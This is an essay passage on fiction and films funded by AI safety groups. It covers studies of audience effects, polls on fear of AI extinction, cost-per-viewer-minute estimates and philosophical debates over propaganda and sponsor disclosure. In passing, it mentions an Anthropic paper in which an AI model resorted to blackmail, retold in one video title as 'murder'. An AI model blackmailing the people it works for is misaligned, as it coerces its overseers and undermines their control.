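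Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned British filmgoers before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. In the short term, viewers became more concerned about climate change and said they felt motivated to act. But they also became less likely to believe that climate change would cause extreme events, apparently because they had trouble telling the film's science from its fiction. Many also didn't know what they could do to help.

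This result is awkward for AI safety organizations because a spectacular film made people more worried but less convinced of the particular danger it showed. Jonathan Nolan fears a similar effect, that Hollywood has inoculated the public against AI risk. The British study is some evidence that this can happen, although it measured the effect of one film about another subject.

### What AI films seem to do

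In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues used a University of Texas at Austin survey to test the link between entertainment and beliefs about AI. In spring 2020, they questioned 1,222 people in the United States, chosen to match the population in age, education and gender. Of these, 560 said they got information about AI from entertainment, almost as many as got it from the news. Far fewer respondents said AI could take over the world (228) than said it could replace human jobs (624).

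People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe in an AI takeover. They were more likely to think that AI could take jobs or spy on people, but so were people who followed the news.

The researchers also asked whether entertainment portrays AI realistically. People who thought so were 1.3 times as likely to believe AI could take over the world, which sounds like the effect that AI safety organizations worry about. The published counts are less impressive. About 24% of those who found the portrayals realistic believed in a takeover, compared with 19% of those who found them unrealistic. In groups of 455 and 175 people, chance could easily produce a gap that small. (The result that Nader and colleagues call statistically significant presumably also takes in people who gave neither answer.)

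Respondents who found the portrayals realistic were also more optimistic about AI and less worried about their jobs. *The Terminator* doesn't seem to have frightened this audience. Asked about particular titles, 57% called the AI in *Black Mirror* realistic and 54% said the same of *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system, but only 35% said it of the *Terminator* films.

The Texas study can't show that entertainment strongly shapes how people see AI, although Scientific American cites it for that claim. Participants took the survey only once, and none were assigned anything to watch. Someone may find *Black Mirror* realistic because she already distrusts technology. The survey also relied on people's own accounts of where they get information, which may leave out things they learned from films without realizing it. The study is best read as finding little sign of a large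 effect, but it couldn't have ruled one out.

None of the organizations in the table seems to have published a randomized test of its own films. This is strange, since FLI paid for films and prizes over eight years and many of the people involved admire careful evidence. An online test with 1,000 viewers would cost much less than a grand prize.

### What the public now thinks

The Seismic Foundation found that the public ranks existential risk last among AI concerns. This ranking shows that other AI concerns worry people more, but it doesn't measure how worried they are about existential risk.

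Trippenbach and colleagues describe the foundation's most detailed test. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI, four at a time, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked that theme fourth.

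One of the worst-performing messages was a one-sentence story in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. The researchers concluded that concrete warnings work better than vivid storytelling. But people can't become absorbed in a single sentence, so the test provides almost no evidence about the effect of a 27-minute film.

The same paper reports that around 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Both results can be true, because parents who think AI could end the world may still act first on a more immediate concern, such as their child's chatbot.

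How people rank their concerns about AI also depends on which concerns a survey lists. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. asked about 16 concerns, and the top ones were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Participants were much more worried about society than about themselves, which fits poorly with Seismic's advice to make the danger personal.

Polls from September 2026 show a lot of concern about extinction:

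- Public First, polling 2,064 American adults for Politico on September 13–15, found that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, as The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported. Together they make up 63%.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most of 2,051 adults worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that even more worried about people using AI to harm others.
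- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Its respondents, too, were much more worried about people misusing AI.

Job loss is still the most common worry about AI, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*. The article reports a Pew survey in which 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024.

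The news is a much simpler explanation for the concern than fiction. In the days around the Politico poll, current and former Anthropic employees warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive called for a slower pace. People who had never seen an FLI film would have heard about this.

A longer comparison also suggests that films weren't the main cause. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of American liberals concerned about this outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest figures, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups could watch the same films in those three years, but only liberals became more worried. Politics probably explains more of that gap, since Donald Trump's government, which liberals distrust, has sided with fast development. A film could still have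 contributed by making the warnings easier to picture, but these polls can't show that.

Concern about AI also doesn't always lead people to support what FLI wants. In the Politico poll, 48% favored pausing AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News found that most people wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely, partly because they thought the United States had to keep ahead of China. A ban on superintelligence falls somewhere between slowing AI down and stopping it completely, and support for it probably depends on how a pollster describes it.

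### Minutes per dollar

Some funders have counted attention because they had no measure of belief. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch tried to do for AI safety what the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health. He worked with Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety videos.

Abramovitch's unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute. He multiplied a video's views by its length and by the share that people typically watch, for which he assumed 33% if a creator gave him no data. He then multiplied the result by three weights:

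- how valuable the audience is, where 1 stands for a random human being
- how well the video conveys its message, compared with an average video by Rob Miles
- how closely the message matches what the funder wants people to hear, from −1 to 1

Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar, with unpaid time counted as a cost. Paying YouTube to promote an existing video buys about eight unadjusted minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advertisement also buys about eight, or 24 when adjusted upward for its mostly American audience.

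Cost-effectiveness estimates can depend more on the weights than on the data. Abramovitch estimated that Miles's videos had received about 31.6 million viewer-minutes for roughly $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar. But he gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, which raises the figure to about 380. He chose that weight after asking around 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and all of them thought of Miles first. He met most of them at two San Francisco gatherings. Three told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos, which is better evidence of influence than viewing time, but a very small sample.

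The creator of The Inside View also disputed the data in the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post. He said that Abramovitch had underestimated his TikTok viewing time by a factor of about ten. He pointed out that the 17 million views listed for FLI's podcast were for FLI's whole YouTube channel. About 12 million of those were for its films about slaughterbots and nuclear war, and closer to one million were for the podcast itself. Abramovitch replied that he had meant to count the whole channel and that FLI hadn't yet sent him its figures, and he invited readers to use their own weights.

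He also warned that he had measured the average return on money already spent, while a funder needs to know what additional money would achieve. Mox, the San Francisco venue where he had asked some of his questions, nevertheless cited about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar as a reason to pay 20 new creators for three months. Those creators would probably do worse than established channels, since most new channels fail.

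*Writing Doom* does well by this measure. If it cost $20,000 and viewers watched a third of it on average, it produced about 225 minutes of viewing per dollar before any weighting. A short drama therefore looks about as efficient as a good explainer, but the figure excludes any unpaid work and comes from one unusually successful film. Including the other contest winners, which also cost FLI money, would lower the average.

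Ranking videos by the actions they prompt gives a different result. In May 2025, a small YouTube channel called Siliconversations released a video that repeatedly urged viewers to email their political representatives through a ControlAI tool. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* compares it with a polished animation, also made with ControlAI, that had 1.4 million views but, its author believes, produced many fewer emails.

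Emails from viewers are a poor measure on their own, because they can come from people who were already convinced, and they miss anyone who changes career three years later. The European AI & Society Fund's *Shaping the AI debate* reports a related complaint from campaign groups, that funders who demand immediate, measurable results push them away from the slow work of changing what society believes. This pressure has hurt fiction more than most kinds of campaigning, since a drama seldom ends by telling viewers whom to email. But slow effects can be measured too, by asking viewers what they believe before they watch and again a year later.

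## Is it propaganda, and does it make bad art?

A randomized test can show whether a film changes what viewers believe, but not whether it was legitimate for its makers to change beliefs that way. Critics of sponsored fiction with a message complain that it is propaganda and that it is bad art, and either can be true without the other. Many tedious films promote no cause, while Jonathan Swift wrote *A Modest Proposal*, his 1729 satire about selling Irish babies as food, for a political cause, and people still enjoy reading it.

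### Two definitions of propaganda

The philosopher Sheryl Tuttle Ross (2002), in *Understanding Propaganda*, sets four conditions for propaganda:

- Somebody intends to persuade.
- The audience is a socially significant group of people.
- The persuader acts for a political organization, institution or cause.
- The message is *epistemically defective*, meaning that it is false or inappropriate, or leads people to other beliefs that they have no good reason to hold.

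The last condition separates propaganda from ordinary campaigning, and a message can meet it even if every word is true. Ross's example is Bayer's claim that "No aspirin has been proven more effective." All aspirin works equally well at the same dose, so the claim is accurate, but shoppers may conclude that Bayer's is the best.

*The Defectiveness of Propaganda* defends Ross's definition and argues that a story isn't defective just because somebody made it up. It also adds two requirements to the definition: the persuader must have a direct political aim, and must have known about the defect or been at fault for not knowing. Without the second requirement, a politician who carefully repeated today's climate science would become a propagandist if researchers corrected it in 2087.

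Jason Stanley (2016), in *Precis of How Propaganda Works*, distinguishes two kinds of propaganda by how they use political ideals such as freedom and equality. *Supporting propaganda* uses an ideal to stir up emotion without giving reasons, in order to advance that ideal. *Undermining propaganda* uses an ideal to promote something that damages that ideal, as when Southerners defended secession, and therefore slavery, in the name of freedom.

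Stanley thinks propaganda can serve a good purpose, and gives the example of *Shuffle Along*, a 1921 Broadway show by Black writers and performers. Its title led white audiences to expect familiar stereotypes, but its jazz showed them a much richer picture of Black life. So a film can be propaganda in Stanley's sense without being objectionable. In Ross's 2002 sense, propaganda always has something wrong with its message, even if its maker had excellent motives.

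### Four cases

An adviser who corrects a script is the easiest case to judge. Murray Shanahan fixed a few phrases in *Ex Machina* because Alex Garland had asked for his opinion. He wasn't campaigning for anything, so neither definition of propaganda applies. That could change if an organization with a policy demand supplied the expert and she presented her forecast of an AI takeover as settled science. If the forecast reached the screen, the case would meet all of Ross's conditions. It would also resemble one of Stanley's examples of undermining propaganda, in which oil companies set up "science" institutes to promote anti-science policies.

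*Slaughterbots* is labeled as advocacy, and it clearly meets three of Ross's conditions for propaganda. Stuart Russell appears at the end to say what he wants, but Ross doesn't require propaganda to be secret. Whether the film meets the fourth condition depends on what it leads viewers to believe. Paul Scharre's complaint about defenses doesn't settle this, because Russell said he knew of no effective ones.

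The film's remedy is a bigger problem. Viewers could easily conclude that a treaty would have saved the murdered senators, though a treaty would do little to prevent such a small attack. On that point, the film is probably propaganda in Ross's sense, even though Russell has a reasonable case for a treaty against mass production. By Stanley's definition, it would be supporting propaganda if the fear it arouses on behalf of security and freedom is unfounded. Much of the disagreement between Russell and Scharre is about whether that fear is well founded.

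FLI's contests are harder to classify because FLI rewards a message that other people write. Ross considers how people use a work as well as why its author made it. Richard Wagner didn't write his operas for the Nazis, for example, but the Nazis gave them a new political meaning. A winning entry about superintelligence may be accurate and still belong to a misleading selection. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* describes a national news service that reports a battle with light losses and leaves out one with heavy losses. FLI scored entries mainly on how well they conveyed the risk, so its gallery was unlikely to include a skeptic's film. The gallery would mislead visitors who took it for a survey of what artists think about AI, but not those who understood that it presents FLI's side of the argument.

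An undisclosed payment is the worst of the four cases. Suppose a YouTuber secretly takes $10,000 from an AI safety group and tells her followers that she has become worried about superintelligence. Everything she says about AI may be true, but her followers trust her partly because they think she came to the subject on her own. This false belief makes her message defective in Ross's sense. The message also fits Stanley's idea of undermining propaganda, because she relies on people's respect for independent opinion while making such opinions less trustworthy. FLI's program for creators requires them to disclose its support.

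### A film for the other side

Disclosure doesn't remove Suzy Shepherd's worry about message films. On the Future of Life Institute's own podcast, she said she was cautious about making any fiction film with a message "because it just feels like propaganda." She believed the message of *Writing Doom* and wasn't trying to manipulate anyone, but she was uneasy because she knew she could have made another film about how AI risk isn't important at all.

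Shepherd thinks films based on bad intellectual positions can be as good as films based on good ones, and are often better. She said a film with an absurd theory about the US government would be much easier to make than one showing a mixture of complicated people, some selfish and some trying hard. She called making her own film "a bit like ethically dubious," then said that was slightly too strong.

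Her argument is sound but limited. A fact counts as evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If a talented director could make an equally frightening film whether or not AI is dangerous, a viewer's fear is not evidence about AI. The same applies to a film that leaves a viewer hopeful.

Making such a film isn't necessarily dishonest. A good lawyer could often have argued the other side just as well, and courts still let her speak. But jurors also hear from her opponent and examine the evidence themselves, while most people who watch *Writing Doom* will do neither.

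Gus Docker, the podcast's host, replied that people can watch the film, then look up the arguments and find that they have substance. Shepherd agreed that this film was well supported. Viewers can check the line about Stockfish by playing against the program, which will beat them, but they can't check whether taking over the world is enough like chess for the comparison to matter. People who look for an expert consensus may also find that it contradicts the film. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts in universities and companies see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species.

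Few viewers will look anything up. Shepherd called fiction "a bit more sneaky" than documentary because the audience doesn't expect to learn something. Docker said that people may have a healthy resistance to anyone who tries to inform them, and that fiction lowers that resistance a little. He meant this as praise, but a less resistant viewer is also less likely to check what the story tells them.

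The reply would be stronger if filmmakers made their claims easier to check, as FLI did with its annotated backstory to *Artificial Escalation*. A funder could also link to the best short criticism of the film. FLI already put *Don't Fear the Terminator* on the reading list for its contest entrants, and it could show it to the entrants' audiences too.

### When viewers don't know who paid

AI safety organizations can also point out that they put their names on their films. American broadcasting law similarly requires a station that receives anything of value for airing something to say so and name whoever provided it. The rule exists because audiences are entitled to know "by whom they are being persuaded," according to FCC (2000), the federal broadcasting regulator's decision in the best-known dispute of this kind.

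That dispute involved a cause almost everyone supported. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Big Brother or Small Beer?*, Congress authorized the White House drug office in late 1997 to buy $1 billion of anti-drug advertising over five years. For every commercial the office bought, the network owed it free airtime of the same value. Networks had to fill at least 51% of that airtime with public service announcements, but the office let them earn credit toward the rest by airing episodes about the harm done by drugs or alcohol.

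Suppose the office bought $1 million of advertising from a network, which then owed it another $1 million of airtime. If an episode of a hospital drama earned $400,000 in credit, the network could sell that much of the owed airtime to a car company instead. The office would have paid for the story by giving up that airtime. Salon's *The quiet death of prime-time propaganda* (2001) puts the networks' total gain at an estimated $25 million and names *ER* and *The Drew Carey Show* among the programs involved.

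Salon exposed the arrangement on January 13, 2000. The next day, The New York Times' *In Deal With TV Networks, U.S. Drug Office Is Reviewing Scripts* (2000) reported that officials had looked at more than 100 episodes in advance. Barry McCaffrey, who ran the drug office, answered that his office had "at no time" dictated a show's content, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2000). He may have been right, but a network that had lost credit for one script could work out what the office wanted from the next without being told.

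Members of Congress disagreed about how bad this was. In the House Committee on Commerce's *The White House, the Networks and TV Censorship* (2000), a hearing transcript, the Republican Billy Tauzin compares the office to a governor who reads the newspapers and gives a tax credit to those whose columns he likes. The Democrat Edward Markey replies that Congress had told the office to work with the entertainment industry, and says that as a boy he learned much more from the Lone Ranger than from the cereal advertisements. His colleague John Dingell points out that the Los Angeles Times had reported part of the plan in 1998, so the arrangement was not a complete secret, though people watching *ER* could still have been unaware of it.

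Robert Corn-Revere, a lawyer who testified, said the United States should resist using propaganda "regardless of the merits of any particular message," according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Congress looks at relationship between government, TV networks*. AI safety funders should take this seriously, because the drug office's supporters thought lives were at stake and children would benefit, and an organization trying to prevent human extinction could use the same argument to excuse almost anything.

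The FCC did not punish the networks. It agreed that the credit was a form of payment, but the office decided whether to grant it only after an episode had first aired, and it refused a significant number of requests. The networks therefore had no firm promise of payment that would have triggered the disclosure rule. They should have named the office when they reran episodes that had already earned credit and knew they would be paid again, but the FCC only cautioned them to do so in future.

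The decision also shows that viewers may learn little from a credit. The WB network had ended two episodes with a line crediting the drug office with "Technical Guidance." The FCC said this wouldn't have met the disclosure rule because it didn't mention any payment. A film credit thanking an AI safety institute for its advice would be equally uninformative if the institute had also helped pay for the script. A better credit would name the funder and disclose whether it could demand changes.

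The drug office ended the program in May 2001, but a related dispute continued over its public service announcements. In 2002, the FCC ruled that these had to name the office as their sponsor. NORML's *Ad Council Challenges FCC Ruling* (2002) reports that the Ad Council, which coordinates American public service advertising, asked the FCC to reconsider because naming the sponsor would "undermine the effectiveness" of the campaign. NORML campaigns for legal marijuana and had brought the complaint, so it was not a neutral source. But if the Ad Council was right, the announcements worked partly because viewers didn't know the drug office had sponsored them.

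Salon ended its 2001 report with a warning about the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was offering $300,000 a year to an organization that would get public health storylines into television dramas. This appears to be how the CDC began supporting Hollywood, Health & Society, the office that FLI later funded. That office gives writers advice they can ignore and doesn't pay them to use it, which is an important difference. But viewers of an episode it advised on still have no easy way to learn who pays for the advice.

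The Pentagon has influenced many more scripts than the drug office did. Filmmakers who want to use American warships, military aircraft or bases must show the Defense Department their script, and if officials object to part of it, the filmmakers can change it or give up the help. The filmmakers of *Top Gun* (1986) made the hero's love interest a civilian because the Navy objected to a romance between an officer and an enlisted woman. The Navy refused to help with *Crimson Tide* (1995), which is about a mutiny on a nuclear submarine. Filmmakers who get help usually thank the military in the closing credits, but they don't say there what they changed.

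This influence is hard to notice because nobody has to lie. Military films that please the Pentagon are cheaper to make, so audiences see more of them. AI safety organizations have less opportunity to exert this kind of influence because they have no equipment comparable to an aircraft carrier to lend, and writers can get their advice elsewhere. AI companies are closer to the Pentagon's position. A filmmaker who wants to consult an AI laboratory's engineers, use its unreleased tools or film in its offices has to ask the company, which can ask to see the script.

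### Google's films and the "doomer" charge

The last reply to Shepherd is that others will make persuasive films about AI even if AI safety organizations don't. Google already does, through its AI on Screen program. In 2025, the Los Angeles Times described the first two shorts. In *Sweetwater*, directed by Michael Keaton and written by his son, Sean Douglas, a man visits his childhood home and finds a hologram of his dead mother, a celebrity. In *Lucid*, an unhappy couple try a device that lets them share a dream.

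Neither premise sounds like an advertisement, and in both the technology could hurt someone. The films are probably further from propaganda than *Slaughterbots*, because Google names itself as the sponsor and doesn't end them with a policy demand. But Google sells AI, and it ruled out doomsday tales, the kind of story most likely to make people want less AI. FLI's 2024 contest excluded reassuring stories almost as firmly, so any objection to Google choosing which futures audiences see also applies to FLI.

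The two sponsors don't have equal resources, however. In *Art and Fear of Propaganda*, the artist Steve Lambert (2021) argues that worrying about art becoming propaganda favors the wealthy and powerful. This makes sense, because people who like things as they are have less need of art that demands change. But AI safety organizations would be in an awkward position to make this argument. They are much poorer than Google, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that rich technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade to get elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously.

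Google's films give FLI a good reason to make its own, but not to make them misleading. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* questions the idea that only good propaganda can defeat bad propaganda, and notes that American women won important rights in the 1970s partly through arguments in court. Two opposing films would at least give viewers more to think about than one, if the same people saw both.

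Allies of the AI companies accuse the safety funders of running a propaganda campaign themselves. David Sacks, formerly in charge of White House AI policy, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative feelings about AI. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Donald Trump say the "doomers" are holding back American progress and promoting regulation that would favor Anthropic.

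The charge about Anthropic has some basis. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's most important donors, were early investors in the company. But FLI wants to ban the development of superintelligence, which would stop Anthropic and its rivals from building it. Anthropic says all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, denies that safety advocates are raising the alarm to help AI companies, but he sees a real risk that many advocates are "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

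Chris Lehane of OpenAI and others made a more serious accusation when they blamed inflammatory talk from doomers after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. An account in the suspected attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That doesn't show that the book caused the attack, and a warning can be true even if a reader responds to it with violence. But people who tell audiences that a few companies may kill everyone should expect that someone will eventually take it as a reason for violence, so they have a duty to say clearly that it isn't one.

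The creators themselves are open to a narrower criticism. Drew Spartz had some basis in Anthropic's paper for changing "blackmail" to "murder" in a video title, just as Bayer's claim about aspirin was accurate, but either could mislead a hurried reader. Hank Green gave a better answer to the charge of one-sidedness when he said he wanted his viewers to hear a variety of views. His unsponsored interviews have included critics of the AI companies' hype as well as a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It*.

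### How a message can spoil a story

A film can be honest and still be dreary. Areo's *Separating Art from Propaganda* (2018) makes the bluntest version of the artistic complaint, that writing meant to bring every reader to the same conclusion leaves nothing to interpret and so can't be art. This can't be right as a definition, because it would exclude *A Modest Proposal*, but it is more useful as a description of how such writing usually goes wrong.

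Writers have long made a milder version of the complaint. Anton Chekhov told his publisher in 1888 that an artist has to state a problem correctly but doesn't have to solve it. Flannery O'Connor thought a story probably wasn't very good if you could separate its theme from it. A writer working for a cause starts with a theme that is already separate from the story, and the funder has often published that theme on its website.

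A required message tends to cause trouble first in the ending. If the story has to show that superintelligence is dangerous, the characters who trust the machine have to be wrong, and an experienced viewer will know this within minutes. A writer with that message to deliver and a contest deadline can discover halfway through that the frightened researcher is right but unbearable, but can't discover that she is mistaken, as a writer without a thesis could.

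Characters also suffer because the writer needs them to say certain things. Shepherd worked hard to avoid this, but she admitted that *Writing Doom* is still "a little bit of a lecture." She matched her characters to sections of the audience, which is sensible campaigning but a risky way to create characters, because a young woman who is there to represent her generation can't easily surprise anyone.

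Docker suggested adding an elderly character so that the film would have something for his grandfather. Shepherd described her own grandfather, who is frightened by what is happening and knows he won't live to find out whether humanity survives. Shepherd's grandfather would be a much better character than a spokesman for the old, because his situation is already a story and he doesn't need an opinion about AI.

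Sponsors may pay to remove ambiguity from a story. Channel One, which broadcast news programs in schools, submitted anti-drug segments for credit from the White House drug office. According to Salon (2001), the office rejected segments that were too general, too equivocal or not explicit enough. An official who has to justify a budget has good reason to prefer a segment that nobody could misunderstand, but many good stories can be understood in more than one way. Ross took the idea of epistemic defectiveness from the philosopher Noël Carroll, but she dropped his view that ambiguity alone makes a message defective, because too much art would then count as defective.

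### What philosophers say about truth in fiction

The philosophers Peter Lamarque and Stein Haugom Olsen went further in *Truth, Fiction, and Literature* (1994), arguing that literature isn't a way of establishing truths about the world and that a literary work doesn't get its value from true statements. A tragedy may suggest that people can't escape their fate. Critics discuss how the play develops this idea, but they don't investigate whether it is true, and readers don't think less of *Oedipus Rex* if they decide that people can escape their fate.

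If Lamarque and Olsen are right, an accurate account of misalignment won't make a novel better as literature. An AI safety organization can still want accuracy for other reasons, but it shouldn't expect literary critics to reward it. Their view seems too strong for realistic fiction, though. Readers do criticize novels for being sentimental or for making grief look easy, and part of what they mean is that people aren't like that.

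Martha Nussbaum gives fiction a bigger role in moral life. In *Love's Knowledge* (1990), she argued that novels such as Henry James's can train readers to notice the details of other people's situations that general rules leave out. She later defended Charles Dickens's *Hard Times*, a novel with an obvious message, because it makes readers care about people an economist might treat as numbers. By her standard, a story about AI could be valuable if it showed exactly how a decent engineer talks herself into releasing a system she doesn't trust, but it would fail if the engineer were there only to illustrate recklessness.

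Carroll's position is between these two. He thinks stories seldom teach new moral principles but can deepen people's understanding of what they already believe by making them apply it to a particular case. Most viewers already know that a charming employee may be hiding something. A film can help them see what it would mean to be unable to tell, though it isn't evidence that real AI systems behave that way. Carroll also argues that a moral flaw can be an artistic flaw if it stops audiences from responding in the way the work depends on. His example is *American Psycho*, whose violence kept many readers from enjoying the satire. Heavy-handed preaching can do similar damage if it makes viewers think about the sponsor when they should be afraid for a character.

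### Works that survived their message

Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) is the usual example of a message novel that worked. It turned many Northern readers against slavery and sold about 300,000 copies in the United States in its first year. A century later, James Baldwin called it "a very bad novel." He thought its sentimentality let readers feel virtuous without having to see Black characters as complicated human beings. His criticism is compatible with the book's influence, because a novel can persuade readers without being good art.

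Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* (1906) to win people over to socialism and ended it with socialist speeches, which few readers now admire. Readers remembered the filth in the Chicago meatpacking plants, where Sinclair had spent seven weeks researching the book. Congress passed food safety laws that year, but the workers got very little. Sinclair said he had aimed at the public's heart and hit its stomach by accident. A funder might conclude that paying for a writer's research is better than specifying her message, though it would have to accept that readers may take away something other than what it intended.

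*Dead Man Walking* (1995) is a more recent test. Its director, Tim Robbins, made it to oppose the death penalty, and Ross thinks it may well be propaganda because it shows a murderer strapped to the execution table like Christ on the cross. But the film also cuts from the execution to the murders, so the audience can't forget his victims. This makes Ross's reading less convincing and the film better, because viewers who support the death penalty can recognize their own reasons on screen.

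All this suggests that a message harms a work least when the writer knows a great deal about the people involved and gives the other side a serious argument. A writer can do both without being neutral, but it is difficult under a contest's rules, with a few minutes of screen time to explain superintelligence.

Few professional critics seem to have reviewed fiction paid for by AI safety organizations, so there is little direct evidence on whether it makes bad art. The best review is Rock Paper Shotgun's, of the *Civilization V* mod. The reviewer already shared the designers' fears, so he wasn't rejecting the message. He complained about the visible risk counter, and Mike Cook complained that disaster always comes unless players prevent it. These complaints describe the usual faults of didactic fiction, a lack of ambiguity and a fixed outcome, which here weakened the argument as well as the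 game.
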